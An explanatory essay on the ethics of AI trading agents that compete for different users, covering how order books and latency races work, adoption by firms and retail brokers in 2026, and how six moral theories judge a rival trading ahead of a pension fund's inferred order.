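# The ethics of AI agents that compete for different users, with automated stock trading as the main case

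## How agents for different users come to compete in a market

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions, such as placing stock orders, for a person or firm, called its principal. When agents with different principals pursue the same scarce thing, one principal's gain can be another's loss, and people who have no agent can lose too. The ethics of competing agents concerns what an agent may do to these other people while serving its principal. Financial trading is the most developed example. Trading programs have competed with each other for decades, and law and custom already distinguish hard competition from cheating, though they sometimes draw the line in different places.

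Suppose two savers, Ana and Ben, each tell an agent to buy 100 shares in the same company at the best price it can get. Ana and Ben are the principals. The exchange has only 100 shares for sale at the best price, so one agent will get them and the other will have to pay more. The counterparty is the person or firm on the other side of the trade, in this case the seller. A pension fund that plans to buy shares in the company a minute later is a third party, because the contest between the two agents will change the price it pays even though it takes no part.

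### The order book

How much each agent loses depends on the order book, the exchange's list of open orders to buy and sell. Each order is for a set number of shares at a set price, and it stays on the list until someone accepts it or its owner withdraws it. Traders call orders to buy "bids" and orders to sell "offers". The exchange ranks bids from the highest price down and offers from the lowest price up, putting earlier orders first when prices are equal. A trader who wants to trade immediately accepts the best price on the other side, and the exchange works down the ranking until it has filled that trader's order.

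A small book might look like this at five seconds past ten:

| Rank | Bids (to buy) | Offers (to sell) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 shares at $20.00, since 10:00:01 | 100 shares at $20.02, since 10:00:02 |
| 2 | 100 shares at $20.00, since 10:00:04 | 200 shares at $20.03, since 10:00:01 |
| 3 | 400 shares at $19.98, since 10:00:00 | 300 shares at $20.05, since 10:00:00 |

The gap between the best bid and the best offer, known as the spread, is 2 cents. Ana's agent reaches the exchange first and buys the 100 shares offered at $20.02, paying $2,002. Ben's agent arrives a thousandth of a second later with the same instruction. The cheapest shares are gone, so it buys at $20.03 and pays $2,003. Then the pension fund goes to buy 400 shares. Buying 400 would have cost it $8,013 before the two agents arrived, and now costs $8,018 if nobody has posted new offers in the meantime.

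These are small sums, but an automated trader can repeat such a purchase thousands of times a day.

Either agent could also have waited for a seller. Ana's agent might post a bid at $20.00, behind the 250 shares already waiting at that price, and Ben's agent might do the same a moment later. If someone then sells 350 shares at the best available price, the first two bidders get their 250, Ana gets her 100 for $2,000, and Ben gets nothing. Ben's agent can keep waiting and risk a rise in the price, or it can bid $20.01 and move ahead of everyone at $20.00, since time only decides the order among bids at the same price.

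Much of the order book usually belongs to market makers, firms that keep standing orders both to buy and to sell, and profit from the spread between the two prices. A market maker that bids $20.00 and offers at $20.02 earns 2 cents on every share it buys from one impatient trader and sells to another. In return, those traders get liquidity, the ability to trade a sizeable amount at once without moving the price much. The market maker risks losing money if the share's value changes while its old orders are still standing.

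### What the agents compete for

First place in the queue is the most obvious scarce thing in trading, and the example showed its value. A mispriced offer is usually worth more. Suppose news raises the share's value to $20.50 while the market maker is still offering 100 shares at $20.02. The first agent to buy them gains $48 at the market maker's expense, and the second agent gets none.

Private information is scarce in a different way, because any number of people could know it, but sharing it destroys its value to traders. A trader who knows about tomorrow's takeover bid can buy shares today from people who would refuse to sell at today's price if they also knew. Each purchase pushes the share price up, which leaves less profit for later purchases.

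Liquidity runs short when people most need it. On the ordinary morning in the table, a holder of 250 shares can sell them all at $20.00 each for $5,000. If bad news arrives and the market makers withdraw, leaving bids for 50 shares at $19.90, 100 at $19.50 and 100 at $18.00, the same 250 shares sell for $4,745. If several holders are selling, the quickest gets $19.90 a share, and the slowest gets $18.00 or finds no buyer.

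### Moving money, making value, destroying it

The race between Ana's agent and Ben's only determines which saver pays the extra dollar, since together they pay $4,005 whichever agent arrives first. The trade itself creates value for both sides, because a seller who needs cash for a house and a saver who wants to put money away both prefer the exchange to no exchange. Competition can add to that value. If a second market maker undercuts the first by offering shares at $20.01, later buyers pay less, and some people who found $20.02 too expensive will now trade.

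Rivalry can also reduce the rivals' combined gains. The money Ana and Ben spend on faster agents does not increase the number of cheap shares. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes a subtler case in bargaining, drawn from the theory of delegation. A principal often does better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal is. Principals can choose a human negotiator's temperament only within limits, but they can, in theory, give a software agent almost any preferences.

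Suppose a seller would accept $60 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $100, so a sale would give them $40 of benefit to share. Each tells their agent to hold out for at least $30 of it. The seller's agent then refuses anything under $90 and the buyer's agent refuses anything over $70, so there is no sale and the whole $40 is lost, although each instruction looked sensible. Hadfield and Koh call this a possible "race to the bottom". Their argument is theoretical and they report no measured case, but it shows how agents that follow their instructions perfectly can leave both users worse off than two ordinary people haggling would be.

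### Three kinds of trading agent

How much a principal leaves to an agent depends on how the agent works. The oldest kind follows fixed rules. A programmer writes down every condition ("if the price falls below $20.00, buy 100 shares"), and the program sends the order when the condition is met. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, a London-based standards body run by market participants, gives the example of an algorithm that splits a large order into pieces over the day, aiming for the market's volume-weighted average price. A machine-learning model may forecast the day's prices and volumes, but written rules still decide how to split, time and send the pieces. Someone who objects to what such a program does can find the line of code responsible and the person who wrote it.

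In reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't write the strategy, but lists the available actions, such as posting a bid, withdrawing it or accepting an offer, and defines a reward, such as profit after costs. The program tries actions, often in a simulated market, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. It may settle on a pattern of orders that no one planned. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward to a contract, which never covers every case that may come up. A reward likewise never includes everything the designer cares about, so although these systems optimize, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A reward of profit after costs includes no term for Ben or the pension fund unless someone adds one.

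A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary language and can use tools such as a news search or a broker's order system. Ana could tell it to build up her retirement savings and avoid tobacco companies. She would be leaving the agent to interpret her instruction, including what counts as a tobacco company, and to decide how to carry it out, including what to read, which rumours to believe and when to buy.

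A hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded describes building such an agent in CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*. An AI coding tool wrote the program from plain-language descriptions. The system collects news, web searches and social-media posts, and a language model estimates how likely an event is and judges whether the market price is wrong. A formula called the Kelly criterion then sets the size of the bet, staking a larger share of the funds when the expected advantage is larger. The system runs day and night without supervision. Like many working systems, it is a hybrid, in which the model makes the judgements and fixed rules size the positions.

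### How far such agents are in use in late 2026

Automated trading, broadly defined, is old and very common. FMSB reports that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions. Learning systems play a smaller role. In February 2026, according to FMSB's members, firms mostly used AI in small modules of larger systems to forecast prices, gauge liquidity or recommend a trading venue. Human traders could intervene, and orders had to pass price and size limits outside the AI before reaching the market. As far as FMSB knew, generative AI, which includes language models, was not trading directly. It described autonomous dealing between AIs as "not yet a reality".

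FMSB based this account on conversations with its own members, who have an interest in describing their controls as adequate. A firm with a profitable new method also has little reason to talk about it. Official statements add limited independent support. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly kept autonomous AI to lower-risk work such as research, and that this could change quickly. Her evidence for the first point was FMSB's review. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, from April, made the narrower claim that finance had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would endanger the system as a whole. That claim is consistent with considerable use on a smaller scale.

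Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a higher figure, from a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. That figure covers all of finance, so a bank that uses an agent to sort documents would count.

People in the trade disagree about whether agents will soon replace human traders. On 26 November, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, reported that traders, who have a stake in the answer, expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and relationships between people matter in their work. But one executive in *AI could shrink trader roles*, a Risk.net article, wonders whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an engineer and a risk manager. Human supervision may have to change too. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*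 (2026) for February record members' view that keeping a "human in the loop" may become harder as firms move agents from the back office into the market.

The change has been faster among ordinary investors, though it started from zero. In late May 2026 Robinhood, an American broker with a popular trading app, began to let customers connect their own AI agents to its systems. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. In its results of 29 July, Robinhood (2026) reported that nearly 100,000 customers had such accounts, holding over $100 million in total, or roughly $1,000 per customer. The company has 28.4 million funded customers in all, and $369 billion of assets on its platform.

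By 29 September the number of agent users had passed 150,000, according to Robinhood's (2026) announcement of an agent built into its app. The company said agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, a figure that includes uses of market data as well as trading. The 150,000 agent users were about one in 190 of the 28.7 million funded customers that Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* gives for the third quarter.

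It is less clear how much these agents do unsupervised. In the new built-in version, customers approve each trade by default but can switch approval off, and Robinhood has not published how many do. *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda*, an article in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, adds that customers are responsible for how they use the agents, and that nobody has yet compared the agents' returns with those of other strategies. So it is unknown whether the typical customer gains anything by using one.

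Agents seem to have spread furthest on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, such as a candidate winning an election. The CNA commentary cites a report that bots held 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, and an estimate from the analytics firm LayerHub that AI agents ran more than 30% of its wallets. These figures are weaker evidence, since both are second-hand, one person can own many wallets, and "bot" also covers programs with fixed rules. They don't really conflict with FMSB's account of wholesale markets, because FMSB asked established institutions, and the hydrologist's complaint is that surveys of regulated firms miss people who build an agent at home.

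### People who never chose the agent

Ana chose her agent, and she can set its limits, read its record and switch it off. Robinhood confines each customer's agent to the money in a separate account, which protects the customer if the agent makes a mistake. The separate account doesn't protect Ben or the pension fund from what Ana's agent does to the order book.

The counterparty has at least agreed to trade at a stated price, but a person who sells at $20.02 has not thereby consented to how that price came about, and may know nothing about it. Third parties have agreed to nothing, and even an agent's simple mistakes can affect them. Hadfield and Koh point out that when agents misread what their principals want, the errors cancel out in market prices only if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and average to zero. If many agents err in the same direction, prices stop reflecting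 what people want, which affects both those who use agents and those who do not. Breeden's warning that agents which respond alike could amplify swings in a crisis also assumes that agents do not act independently.

Loyalty to its user is usually a good quality in an agent, as it is in a lawyer or a broker. Ana could reasonably complain if her agent let Ben's trade first out of politeness. But her instructions give Ben no reason to accept what her agent does to him, and loyalty could equally be used to defend what Ben's agent does to her. If loyalty were enough to justify a tactic, both agents would be justified in using it, even if both savers would want the exchange to forbid it.

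## Moral theories for judging competitors

Six moral theories set limits on what a loyal agent may do to other people, and applying each to the same trade is the easiest way to compare them.

A pension fund must buy 100,000 shares in a company. It sends the order in small pieces, because sellers would ask for more if they saw all of it at once. The exchange publishes every trade and every change to the order book, without naming the traders. A rival firm's agent notices a series of similar purchases, infers that a large buyer is at work, and buys 20,000 shares at $20.00 just before the fund would have bought them. It then resells them to the fund at $20.03, so the fund's savers pay $600 more. If the other 80,000 shares cost $20.00 either way, the total price rises by 0.03%, from $2,000,000 to $2,000,600.

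Traders call this order anticipation. Most of the literature on it concerns high-frequency trading, in which programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. *Fairness in Financial Markets*, by the Georgetown University business scholars Angel and McCabe (2013), is an early and much-cited contribution. In a draft sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they distinguish order anticipation from front running, in which a broker who has received a client's large order buys for itself first. The broker betrays a client, whereas the rival has no client relationship with the fund and is guessing from public data.

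The subject became a public dispute in 2014, when Michael Lewis's bestseller *Flash Boys* described the stock market as "rigged" in favour of fast traders. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Ethics, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the HFT Debate* (2015), the Commission's chair quickly rejected the claim, but lawsuits against exchanges and trading firms followed.

### Role morality

Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (Harvard Business Review, 1968) is the best-known defence of sharp practice in business. Carr made the factual claims that ordinary business breaks ordinary moral rules, such as the rule to tell the whole truth, that many business people find this acceptable, and that anyone who refuses to join in is at a serious disadvantage. He concluded that such conduct is right within business, because business is a game with its own ethics. "No one expects poker to be played on the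 ethical principles preached in churches," he wrote. His argument is a form of role morality, the view that a role such as lawyer or trader can permit what would otherwise be wrong.

On Carr's view, the rival's move is acceptable because the rules allow it and experienced players expect it. The fund was also bluffing, since it split its order to hide the size, and the rival read the bluff correctly.

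Two differences weaken the comparison with poker. Poker players choose to play, and they lose their own money. The $600 comes from savers who have never heard of order anticipation, many of whom joined the fund because an employer enrolled them. Carr's facts are also not enough to establish his conclusion. Bribery is wrong even in industries where it is common, where the people who profit from it think it acceptable, and where firms that refuse to pay lose business.

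Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000) is a book-length argument against this kind of defence. Applbaum starts with an extreme case, Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and later the revolutionaries who had the king beheaded. Sanson could say each time that he was only doing his job. Lawyers and managers defend themselves in a similar but milder way. Applbaum examines their arguments, including consent, fair play and good results for the system as a whole, and concludes that institutions ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong.

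One of these arguments is that a role changes what the act is, so that a lawyer who misleads a jury is merely "advocating". A trader might likewise say that the rival was "capturing a short-term signal". That would be true, but the rival was also taking $600 from people's pensions, and the new description doesn't make that any less true.

A defender of role-based permissions can answer that some of them are justified. Most people accept that a defence lawyer may cast doubt on a truthful witness, because trials without such lawyers would convict more innocent people. Applbaum's "ordinarily" allows for such exceptions. But the lawyer's permission depends on what trials achieve, so a trader who claims a similar permission has to show how competition between traders benefits people outside it.

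### Heath's market failures approach

The philosopher Joseph Heath has tried to show this for markets in general. In a review of Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, the legal scholar Rauterberg (2016) places the book between two older theories. Shareholder theorists hold that managers should pursue profit for the owners within the law, while stakeholder theorists want managers to balance the interests of everyone the firm affects. Heath sides largely with the shareholder theorists but adds moral limits, which he derives from the reason for allowing people to seek profit.

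That reason is a theorem, which Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, set out before criticizing Heath's use of it. A distribution is Pareto-efficient if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics states that when everyone in a market pursues their own advantage, the result is Pareto-efficient, provided that certain conditions hold. The main ones are:

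- People have consistent preferences.
- There is a market for everything they care about.
- Trading costs nothing.
- Everyone has the relevant information.
- Nobody is powerful enough to set prices.
- Nobody imposes costs on outsiders except through prices. Pollution breaks this condition.

When one of these conditions fails, profit-seeking can lead to a worse result than the market could have produced, which economists call a market failure. For example, a seller who alone knows that a product is faulty can charge the price of a sound one. Heath derives managers' duties from the conditions, and Endörfer and Larue sum these duties up as "Do not exploit market failures." Managers should minimize the costs they impose on outsiders and compete only through price and quality. Heath thinks managers who keep to the rules can otherwise try to win, without calculating the efficiency of every decision.

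A reviewer of Heath's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that these rules resemble other lists of business duties, but that Heath bases them on efficiency, while others appeal to rights or fairness. Heath hopes this will make the rules less controversial, since improving efficiency means that some people gain and no one loses.

Heath's rules can be used both to criticize and to defend the rival in the pension fund case. The rival did not compete through price or quality, since it sold the fund the same shares for more money, and this counts against it. But with full information, sellers would have known that somebody needed 100,000 shares and would probably not have offered 20,000 of them at $20.00. The fund's low price depended on the sellers' ignorance, which is a market failure, and the rival's purchases moved the price towards the level an ideal market would have reached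 at once. Arguably, the fund and the rival were exploiting the same failure.

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, makes the usual objection to Heath, that no real market meets the conditions. This matters because, according to the theory of the second best, if one condition fails and nobody can repair it, satisfying another may make matters worse. For instance, breaking up a monopoly that pollutes tends to lower prices and raise output, which increases pollution. A trader who avoids exploiting one market failure could therefore make the market less efficient.

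Heath replies that where full efficiency is out of reach, people should instead make exchanges that benefit both sides. Endörfer and Larue think this leaves him with two bad standards to choose from. If traders must act as though the market were perfect, they need information that nobody in an imperfect market has. The rival, for example, would have to know what the shares would cost if every investor's plans were public. If mutual benefit is enough, almost any trade is acceptable. The sellers were content with $20.00, and the fund preferred paying $20.03 to going without, so both of the rival's trades were mutually beneficial and the $600 does not affect the assessment.

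Endörfer and Larue also argue that people can suffer terribly in a perfect market. Suppose Ann grows red apples and Bob grows blue ones. Buyers come to prefer blue apples, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann, who has no savings, starves. There is no market failure, because she was harmed only through a change in prices. The savers' $600 loss is of the same kind, though far smaller. Heath accepts that competition hurts its losers, but holds that its general benefits outweigh the harm and that the state can compensate people through taxes. Endörfer and Larue reply that taxes make the winners pay, so the promise of gains without losses no longer holds.

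Their own proposal keeps the standard of mutual benefit and adds two limits. Traders must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and they must not exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A single $600 loss spread across a large fund would hardly count as significant. A thousand such losses in a year would cost a fund with 50,000 savers $12 each, and somebody would have to decide whether that was significant.

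### Welfare

A welfare theorist, such as a utilitarian, goes straight to the results. The right action is the one that leaves people best off in total, counting everyone it affects. For the pension fund, the sums look like this, compared with a world in which the rival stays out:

| Person or group | Change |
|---|---|
| The fund's savers | Lose $600 |
| The rival's owners | Gain $600, minus the cost of data, staff and computers |
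| Sellers of the 20,000 shares | No change, since they get $20.00 either way |
| Someone who sells 1,000 shares after the price rises | Gains up to $30 |
| Whoever buys those 1,000 shares | Loses up to $30 |

The last two rows are third parties, whose gains and losses cancel out. The gains and losses of the rival and the savers also cancel out, except for the rival's costs, so the trade slightly reduces the total amount of money. A utilitarian would add that a dollar usually matters more to a poor pensioner than to the owner of a trading firm, although a loss of 1.2 cents matters very little to any of the 50,000 savers.

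Angel and McCabe's example of an ordinary market maker shows what would reverse this judgment. One long-term investor is bidding $10.00 for a share and another is offering one at $10.10. A market maker buys from a newly arrived seller at $10.04 and later sells to a new buyer at $10.06. The seller gets 4 cents more than the best bid, the buyer pays 4 cents less than the best offer, and the market maker earns 2 cents. The rival earned a similar margin of 3 cents, but neither the sellers nor the fund got a better price, because the fund was about to buy the same shares from the same people.

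The rival's defenders would say that it makes prices more accurate. Angel and McCabe argue that traders who detect large orders help the price reach its new level sooner. This has some value if the fund is buying because its analysts have found that the company is undervalued. If it is buying because monthly contributions have just come in, the order contains no information about the company. Even in the first case, the fund's own purchases would have raised the price a little later. Few decisions outside the trading business depend on having the right price a second sooner, and rivals may spend a great deal of money to be first.

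A trade may have larger effects on people who take no part in it. In a 2014 lecture, the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that fast traders take part of the reward for studying companies. Investors do useful work by finding out which firms deserve money, and they earn their return by buying before the price rises. If others can detect and copy their purchases, fewer investors will do the research. By contrast, Merritt Fox, Lawrence Glosten and Gabriel Rauterberg argued in 2015 that small investors benefit. Market makers who can spot a large, well-informed buyer lose less money to it, and can then offer everyone else a narrower spread. However, most ordinary people own shares through funds, which place large orders and so bear the cost.

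Industry-wide measurements are of limited help here. *The Mysterious Ethics of High-Frequency Trading* (Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet, 2016) cites several studies in which high-frequency trading made markets more liquid and less volatile, but these results combine market making with order anticipation. Angel and McCabe cite a 2010 study by Jonathan Brogaard, in which high-frequency firms accounted for 68.5% of trading and earned 0.72 cents on every $100 traded. The rival made about 7.5 cents per $100, counting both its purchases and its sales. Brogaard's average is therefore evidence that the industry's margins are thin, but weak evidence about a trade like this one.

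McNamara (2016), in *The Law and Ethics of High-Frequency Trading*, doubts that such accounting can settle the matter, because costs and benefits are hard to establish in complex, opaque markets and the totals leave out what people expected and believed when they agreed to trade. A welfare theorist can reply to the first point that uncertainty is a reason to measure better, for example by comparing exchanges with different rules.

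The second point is harder to answer with data. Suppose the fund's broker had secretly passed the order to the rival. The same $600 would move between the same two parties, so the table would not change. Yet most people would think the leak much worse. The welfare theorist can say that leaks destroy trust in brokers, which is harmful in the long run. That is probably true, but this explanation makes the wrong done to the fund depend on what happens to other people later.

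### Duties and the universal-law test

A duty-based theorist would say that the leak is wrong because the broker agreed to serve the fund and then deceived it. The leak would be wrong even if no one could show a loss in total welfare. On this view, the rival acted wrongly only if it deceived someone or used someone unacceptably.

Cooper and colleagues list three ways to deceive: stating something false, concealing something, and being misleadingly ambiguous. The rival stated nothing false. It did conceal its reason for buying, but the sellers had already offered their shares to anyone at $20.00, so its silence gave them no false belief. The fund knew more about its own order than the rival did, and it worked harder at concealment than anyone, splitting the order to keep sellers from guessing its size. If all concealment in trading is wrong, then the fund also acted wrongly.

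Immanuel Kant's universal-law test is a way to find out whether someone is making an unfair exception of themselves. It has four steps:

1. State the principle behind the action, which Kant called its maxim. The rival's might be: "When public data suggest that someone is about to buy, I will buy first and resell to them at a profit."
2. Imagine that everyone acts on this principle and that everyone knows it.
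3. Ask whether the action would still be possible in that world. Kant's example of failure is borrowing money on a false promise to repay. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and nobody could borrow that way.
4. If the action is still possible, ask whether a rational person could want to live in that world.

Competitive plans usually bring smaller gains when everyone adopts them, so if the third step ruled out every plan with this feature, it would rule out competition. The rival's plan seems to fail this step because, if every trader anticipated large orders, prices would jump at the first sign of one and most of the profit would vanish. The same is true of looking for underpriced shares or arriving early at a sale.

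The false promise fails specifically because it exploits trust, which would disappear if everyone made false promises. Order anticipation exploits accurate public data, which would remain accurate if everyone did it, even if large buyers tried harder to hide. The rival therefore passes the third step. A trader who faked orders would fail it, much as the false promise does, because faked orders fool people only as long as most orders are sincere.

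The fourth step is less clear. The rival's owners will sometimes need to make large purchases themselves, and they could accept paying a little more in exchange for an open market. If order anticipation drove most large investors off public exchanges, its supporters would find it harder to want everyone to do it. So the answer depends partly on how investors would react, and Kant hoped to avoid relying on facts of that kind.

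Kant also held that people should never treat others merely as a means. The rival used the fund to make money, but every trader uses the other side to some extent. This is usually acceptable because the other side can see the terms and refuse them. The fund could see the price of $20.03 and decline, although a fund that has to buy today has less freedom to refuse than one that can wait a month.

Critics of the universal-law test say that the result depends on how the maxim is worded. "I will act on public information" passes easily, but "I will take money from savers and give them nothing" does not. The standard reply is that the maxim should state the principle that guided the person and omit details that made no difference to them. If the rival would have traded the same way against a hedge fund, its maxim should not mention savers.

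This reply is harder to use when the trader is software. Cooper and colleagues avoid attributing beliefs to algorithms, and an agent that learned order anticipation because it was rewarded for profit may have no maxim either. People at the firm may not know which tactic it found. The maxim to test is then the one held by the people who released it, something like "I will run whatever strategy earns money, without finding out what it does to others." This maxim does worse on the test than order anticipation does, because anyone who wanted it as a universal law would have to accept deception by everyone else's agents.

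A trading firm can therefore be at fault for releasing an agent carelessly even if the agent happens to use an acceptable tactic. Seven Pillars Institute's *The Ethics of High Frequency Trading* applies both duty-based and utilitarian reasoning to the tactics themselves, and sensibly concludes that each strategy should be judged separately.

### Fairness and contractualism

Even if the rival told no lies and broke no promises, the fund may complain that the contest was unfair. Angel and McCabe distinguish equal treatment under the rules from equal outcomes. They conclude that high-frequency trading is not unfair in itself, and that its fairness depends on how traders use their speed.

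The rival meets the standard of equal rules because the fund was also allowed to watch the order book and anticipate somebody else's purchases.

Equal access is more doubtful. Exchanges rent out space beside their computers, a service called co-location, so that traders can receive data and send orders sooner. Angel and McCabe see nothing unfair in this, because anyone can rent the space at a published price. McNamara answers that in practice only specialized firms can use it, and that co-location helps create a two-tiered market. How much this objection helps the pension fund's case depends on the fund's size. A large fund could pay for fast connections or hire a broker that has them. An individual saver could not, but their order would be too small to be worth anticipating.

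Equal outcomes would require much more. Angel and McCabe point out that markets have always rewarded people unequally, that society tolerates this for the sake of incentives, and that some investors have always been able to hire better analysts. Anyone who objected to the rival's $600 because the outcomes were unequal would have to object to most of finance.

For a finer assessment they borrow seven dimensions of fairness from the finance scholars Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman. Applied to the pension fund, the dimensions give a mixed result:

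| Dimension | The fund's purchase from the rival |
|---|---|
| Freedom from coercion | The fund could refuse, though it had to buy soon |
| Freedom from misrepresentation | Nobody lied |
| Equal information | The data were public, but the rival may have received them sooner |
| Equal processing power | The rival had the better program |
| Freedom from impulse | Neither side acted rashly |
| Efficient prices | The price adjusted sooner, with a disputed benefit |
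| Equal bargaining power | Other sellers could undercut the rival |

The list does not include weights, so people who agree on every row can still disagree about the total. Angel and McCabe also cite a much stricter principle from Moses Pava and colleagues, that nobody should gain simply by imposing an equal loss on somebody else. The rival appears to have done this, since its gain almost equaled the loss it imposed. Angel and McCabe still treat order anticipation as legitimate, because they credit it with improving prices for others. The strict principle would be hard to accept in any case, because Ana's agent would violate it by reaching the cheap shares before Ben's.

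Another writer they cite, Eugene Heath (not the Joseph Heath of the market failures approach), ties fairness to rules, agreements and recognized expectations. This view also favours the rival, because professional buyers know that others are looking for their large orders and split them up for that reason.

Contractualists choose between such standards by asking which rules people could agree to. In John Rawls's version, people choose without knowing what position they will occupy, so each might turn out to be a retired teacher or the owner of a trading firm. They could ban trading ahead of an order that the trader has inferred. This would save the fund $600, but it would be hard to enforce because much ordinary trading relies on guesses about what others will buy. They could instead let everyone use public data and let large buyers hide their orders as best they can. A cautious person might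 well accept this second rule if the cost to savers stayed small.

In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, a rule is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, and objections are compared one person at a time. If 50,000 savers each lose $12 a year, a utilitarian would count a loss of $600,000, while Scanlon's view considers each saver's $12 complaint separately. Critics see this as a serious weakness, since a firm could then take enormous sums by taking a small enough amount from each person. Contractualists can reply that people may reasonably reject a general permission to take small amounts, because each person would lose money many times under it.

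Cooper and colleagues also appeal to actual consent. They argue that long-term investors have accepted the market's official rules, because these investors know more and more about high-frequency trading, can stay out of the market on any day, and keep coming back. This argument is reasonable for a wealthy person who buys shares as a hobby. It is weaker for a pension fund, which has to invest its members' contributions somewhere, and weaker still for the members.

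### Virtue and divided responsibility

Virtue theorists ask what a person of good character would do. Cooper and colleagues concentrate on prudence, which they trace to an 1830 Massachusetts case, *Harvard College v. Amory*, that required people who manage others' money to handle it as prudent people handle their own. They set three conditions for a prudent trading program: it must stay within its expected behaviour, with monitoring to contain it if it strays; its possible losses must be acceptable; and it must reliably earn more than it costs.

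The rival's agent could satisfy all three. But Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that prudence is not a moral virtue, and that a poker player with a secretly marked deck may be entirely prudent. They therefore require fairness as well, and count a game as fair only if everyone who knew the rules would choose to play. This allows bluffing but rules out the marked deck. They also say that good conduct should serve a market in which people take part freely, data on orders and trades reach everyone in real time, prices reflect the available information, and the system works reliably even under stress.

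By these standards the rival did nothing wrong. The fund can respond by disguising its orders better. Cooper and colleagues think the market improves for everyone over time when one program exploits a weakness in another, because the owners of the weaker program must repair it or go out of business.

They raise the objection that burglary also encourages people to buy better locks, and nobody thinks this is a reason to allow it. They reply that competition between fast traders makes the market work better for long-term investors, whereas society would prefer a world without burglars. This reply is a claim about consequences, and they concede that there is too little information for a firm conclusion about the net benefit. Their theory starts from character, but it therefore depends on the same missing evidence as the welfare theory.

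One common way to hide a large order like the pension fund's is to use a dark pool, a private venue that does not display its orders. Cooper and colleagues compare dark pools to marked decks of cards and think a fair market would normally prohibit them. Under their rules, the fund would lose one of its main defences, while the rival could keep its tactic.

Cooper, Davis and Van Vliet have not moved far from this position since. In *Ethics for Automated Financial Markets* (2020), written with Kumiega, they argue that prudent and ethical programs will evolve towards a more effective market if regulators do not interfere too much, and that this is largely happening already.

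An older kind of virtue ethics is less favourable to the rival. Aristotle distinguished acquiring what a household needs from making money for its own sake. The fund buys shares to pay pensions, and a market maker helps people trade when they want to, but the rival bought shares only to resell them to someone who was already buying them. An Aristotelian might see nothing criminal in this and still think it a poor way to spend a career. Critics object that such judgements are vague and that two decent people could disagree about the rival. The usual reply is that judging character is most useful for habits. A firm that once noticed a large order and profited from it is different from a firm whose whole business is finding pension funds and trading ahead of them.

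When many people build an agent, it is also unclear whose character to judge. Cooper and colleagues treat prudence as a virtue of organizations, an idea they take from a 2013 paper by Davis, Kumiega and Van Vliet on how automation divides responsibility between professions. Traders, engineers and quantitative analysts have different training and codes of conduct. At the rival firm, the trader may ask for a profitable strategy within the law. The analyst builds a model that detects large buyers and checks that its predictions are accurate. The engineer makes sure the software is reliable. Each can meet their own profession's standards without anyone asking how the agent affects savers.

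Davis, Kumiega and Van Vliet found no discussion of the ethics of automation in the codes of three professional bodies for financial engineering and risk management. They wanted firms and the industry to accept duties to outsiders, starting with quality management, the methods manufacturers use to test and monitor their products. This would help with an agent that behaves erratically, but an agent that reliably takes $600 from the fund, exactly as intended, would pass every check unless the firm counted harm to savers as a defect.

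### Where the verdicts diverge

| Theory | Verdict on the rival | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Role morality | Permissible for Carr; Applbaum would want a further justification | A rule of the market against the tactic |
| Market failures | Probably permissible | Proof that the rival had the power to set the price |
| Welfare | Wrong, unless wider benefits exceed its costs | Evidence about spreads and investors' research |
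| Duty | Permissible | A lie, a broken promise or a leaked order |
| Fairness | Permissible under equal rules, doubtful under equal access | The cost of getting the same data |
| Virtue | Permissible for Cooper and colleagues, unworthy for an Aristotelian | Whether the rival does anything else for the market |

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the fund was entitled to the $20.00 price. If the sellers' offers were open to whoever came first, the rival took nothing that belonged to the fund. Someone who shares Stiglitz's view will say that the fund deserved the benefit because it did the useful work, at least if its own research led it to buy. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because large orders tend to push prices up by themselves. If the fund's own buying would have raised the price of those 20,000 shares to $20.02, the rival cost it only one extra cent a share, or $200.

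Theorists also differ in whether they judge trades individually or by their combined effect. A duty-based theorist looks at one trade and finds no lie or broken promise in it, while a welfare theorist looks at thousands of such trades and may find that savers are losing a lot of money for very little benefit. Both can be right, so an exchange could reasonably restrict order anticipation because of its total cost, even if no trader who used it had wronged anyone.

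## The race to reach a mispriced offer first

The rival in the pension fund's case had to guess that a large buyer was at work. A trader can also profit without guessing, by reacting faster than others to public news. When news changes what a share is worth, standing offers stay at their old prices for an instant, and fast agents race to accept them before the traders who made them can cancel. Traders call this "sniping" or latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a computer responds.

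### How a race unfolds

Suppose again that a market maker is offering 100 shares at $20.02.

1. In Chicago, the price of a futures contract on the whole stock index jumps. The company's shares usually move with the index, so they are now worth about $20.52.
2. The market maker's agent sees the jump and sends a message to cancel the offer. Agents at other firms see the same jump and send orders to buy.
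3. The exchange handles the messages one at a time, in order of arrival.
4. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If an order to buy comes first, that firm gets shares worth $2,052 for $2,002, and the market maker loses $50.
5. The exchange tells everyone else that they were too late.

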